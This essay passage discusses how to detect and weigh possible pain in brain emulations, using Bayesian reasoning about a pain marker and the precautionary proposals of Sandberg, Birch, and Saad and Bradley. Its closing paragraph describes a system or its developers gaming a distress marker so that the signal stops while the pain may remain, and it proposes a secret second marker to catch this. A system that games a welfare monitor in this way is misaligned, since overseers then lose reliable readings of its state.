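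Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the researchers think two possibilities are equally likely: the marker appears in 94 percent of tests that cause pain, as it does in people, or it appears in only 6 percent because it doesn't respond to this emulation's pain. One negative reading lowers the chance of pain to 35 percent. If they repeat the same burn, and it either always hurts or never does, more negative readings can't lower the chance below 33 percent. They make it less likely that a working marker is missing the pain, but they don't rule out that the marker doesn't work in this emulation.

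Before researchers could take the marker's absence as reassurance, they would have to confirm that the marker responds when the emulation is in pain. The emulation's reports could help. If it begged them to stop and the marker didn't respond, the marker would clearly be unreliable for this purpose. A mouse emulation couldn't provide such reports.

### Caution without belief

According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes that, while we remain uncertain, we should assume that an emulation may have whatever mental properties its original has, and treat it accordingly. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, we shouldn't pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail either. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems.

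The principle is easy to apply because researchers don't have to answer the first question. They would treat a distress signal from a human emulation as they would one from a human. But the principle may offer too little protection to a faulty emulation, which could be in pain when the original was comfortable. Sandberg himself warns that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that we would have a duty to look after.

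Leaving out the pain system also conflicts with Saad and Bradley's proposal. They rule out simply removing a "pain center" because the simulation would no longer be organized like a human brain, and that organization was our only reason for thinking we knew what it felt. They consider relaxing this rule for changes modeled on human conditions such as asymbolia, but we would first need to understand asymbolia much better. Researchers still disagree about whether people with it feel normal pain.

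In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls for precautions in proportion to the risk. Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility that it has good or bad experiences, and if there is enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. It would be reckless or negligent to put such a system at risk of suffering without considering which precautions are proportionate. A system that falls short of this standard can still be a priority for investigation. Birch doesn't require emulations of animal brains to be intelligent, because they might be sentient without doing anything impressive.

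Birch would have citizens' panels or similar bodies judge whether a measure is proportionate by asking if it is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how we treat similar risks. Birch also proposes licenses for companies that might create sentient systems, and rules that anticipate where the technology is heading.

The book opens with Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 had inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious. She later reported that the suctioning of her airway was terrifying and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. Her case is a good reason to follow Birch's proposal that doctors treat signs of pain in unresponsive patients as they would in conscious ones. The argument is weaker for an emulation, because everyone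 knew that Bainbridge belonged to a species that can feel.

Even so, a reading that is too weak to justify believing the emulation is in pain can justify caution. In the first example, the chance that the emulation is in pain at any given moment is 0.2 percent before the reading (20 percent of 1 percent). An alarm raises it to about 3 percent. We should still think the emulation is probably not suffering. But suppose the pain would be 100 times as bad as interrupting the simulation to prevent it. Interrupting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of pain is above 1 percent, so we should interrupt after an alarm but not without one.

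### What false alarms cost

The marker in the example raises 594 alarms a day, so if researchers paused the simulation for a minute each time, they would lose nearly ten hours a day. A pause would also only postpone the pain, because the emulation would resume in the same state unless they changed something first. Reloading an earlier state would erase whatever the emulation had experienced since, which might itself be a harm. If researchers gave a virtual painkiller after every alarm, they could keep the emulation sedated all day because of false alarms.

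People also stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. With six false alarms for every true one, a technician might well start ignoring them all. A graded response would help. The software could record every alarm and automatically lower the simulated heat, and a person could investigate only if the alarms continued.

Treating emulated animals as if they could certainly suffer could harm living ones. Emulated mice might one day replace real mice in experiments. Suppose an emulated mouse had a 20 percent chance of being able to feel, while a real mouse almost certainly can. Moving a painful experiment from 100 real mice to 100 emulated ones would then reduce the expected number of animals in pain from nearly 100 to 20. A researcher who applied Sandberg's principle strictly would treat both groups alike and have no reason to prefer the emulations. Birch's approach allows researchers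 to take the difference into account, as long as they don't use the lower probability to justify running thousands of times as many experiments.

Caution can also conflict with human safety. In a later paper, Saad and Bradley argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also keeping unaligned ones from threatening humanity. For example, safety researchers may need to put a powerful system under stress to learn how it behaves, and a rule that stopped every test at the first distress signal would prevent them from doing so.

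The cheapest way for a company to avoid these costs would be to adjust its emulation until the distress signal stopped. That might remove the pain, or only the activity that the marker detects. Birch recommends discounting any marker that a system or its designers may have learned to game. Researchers could keep a second marker secret from the developers and check whether it also stopped appearing, though both markers could still miss some pain.
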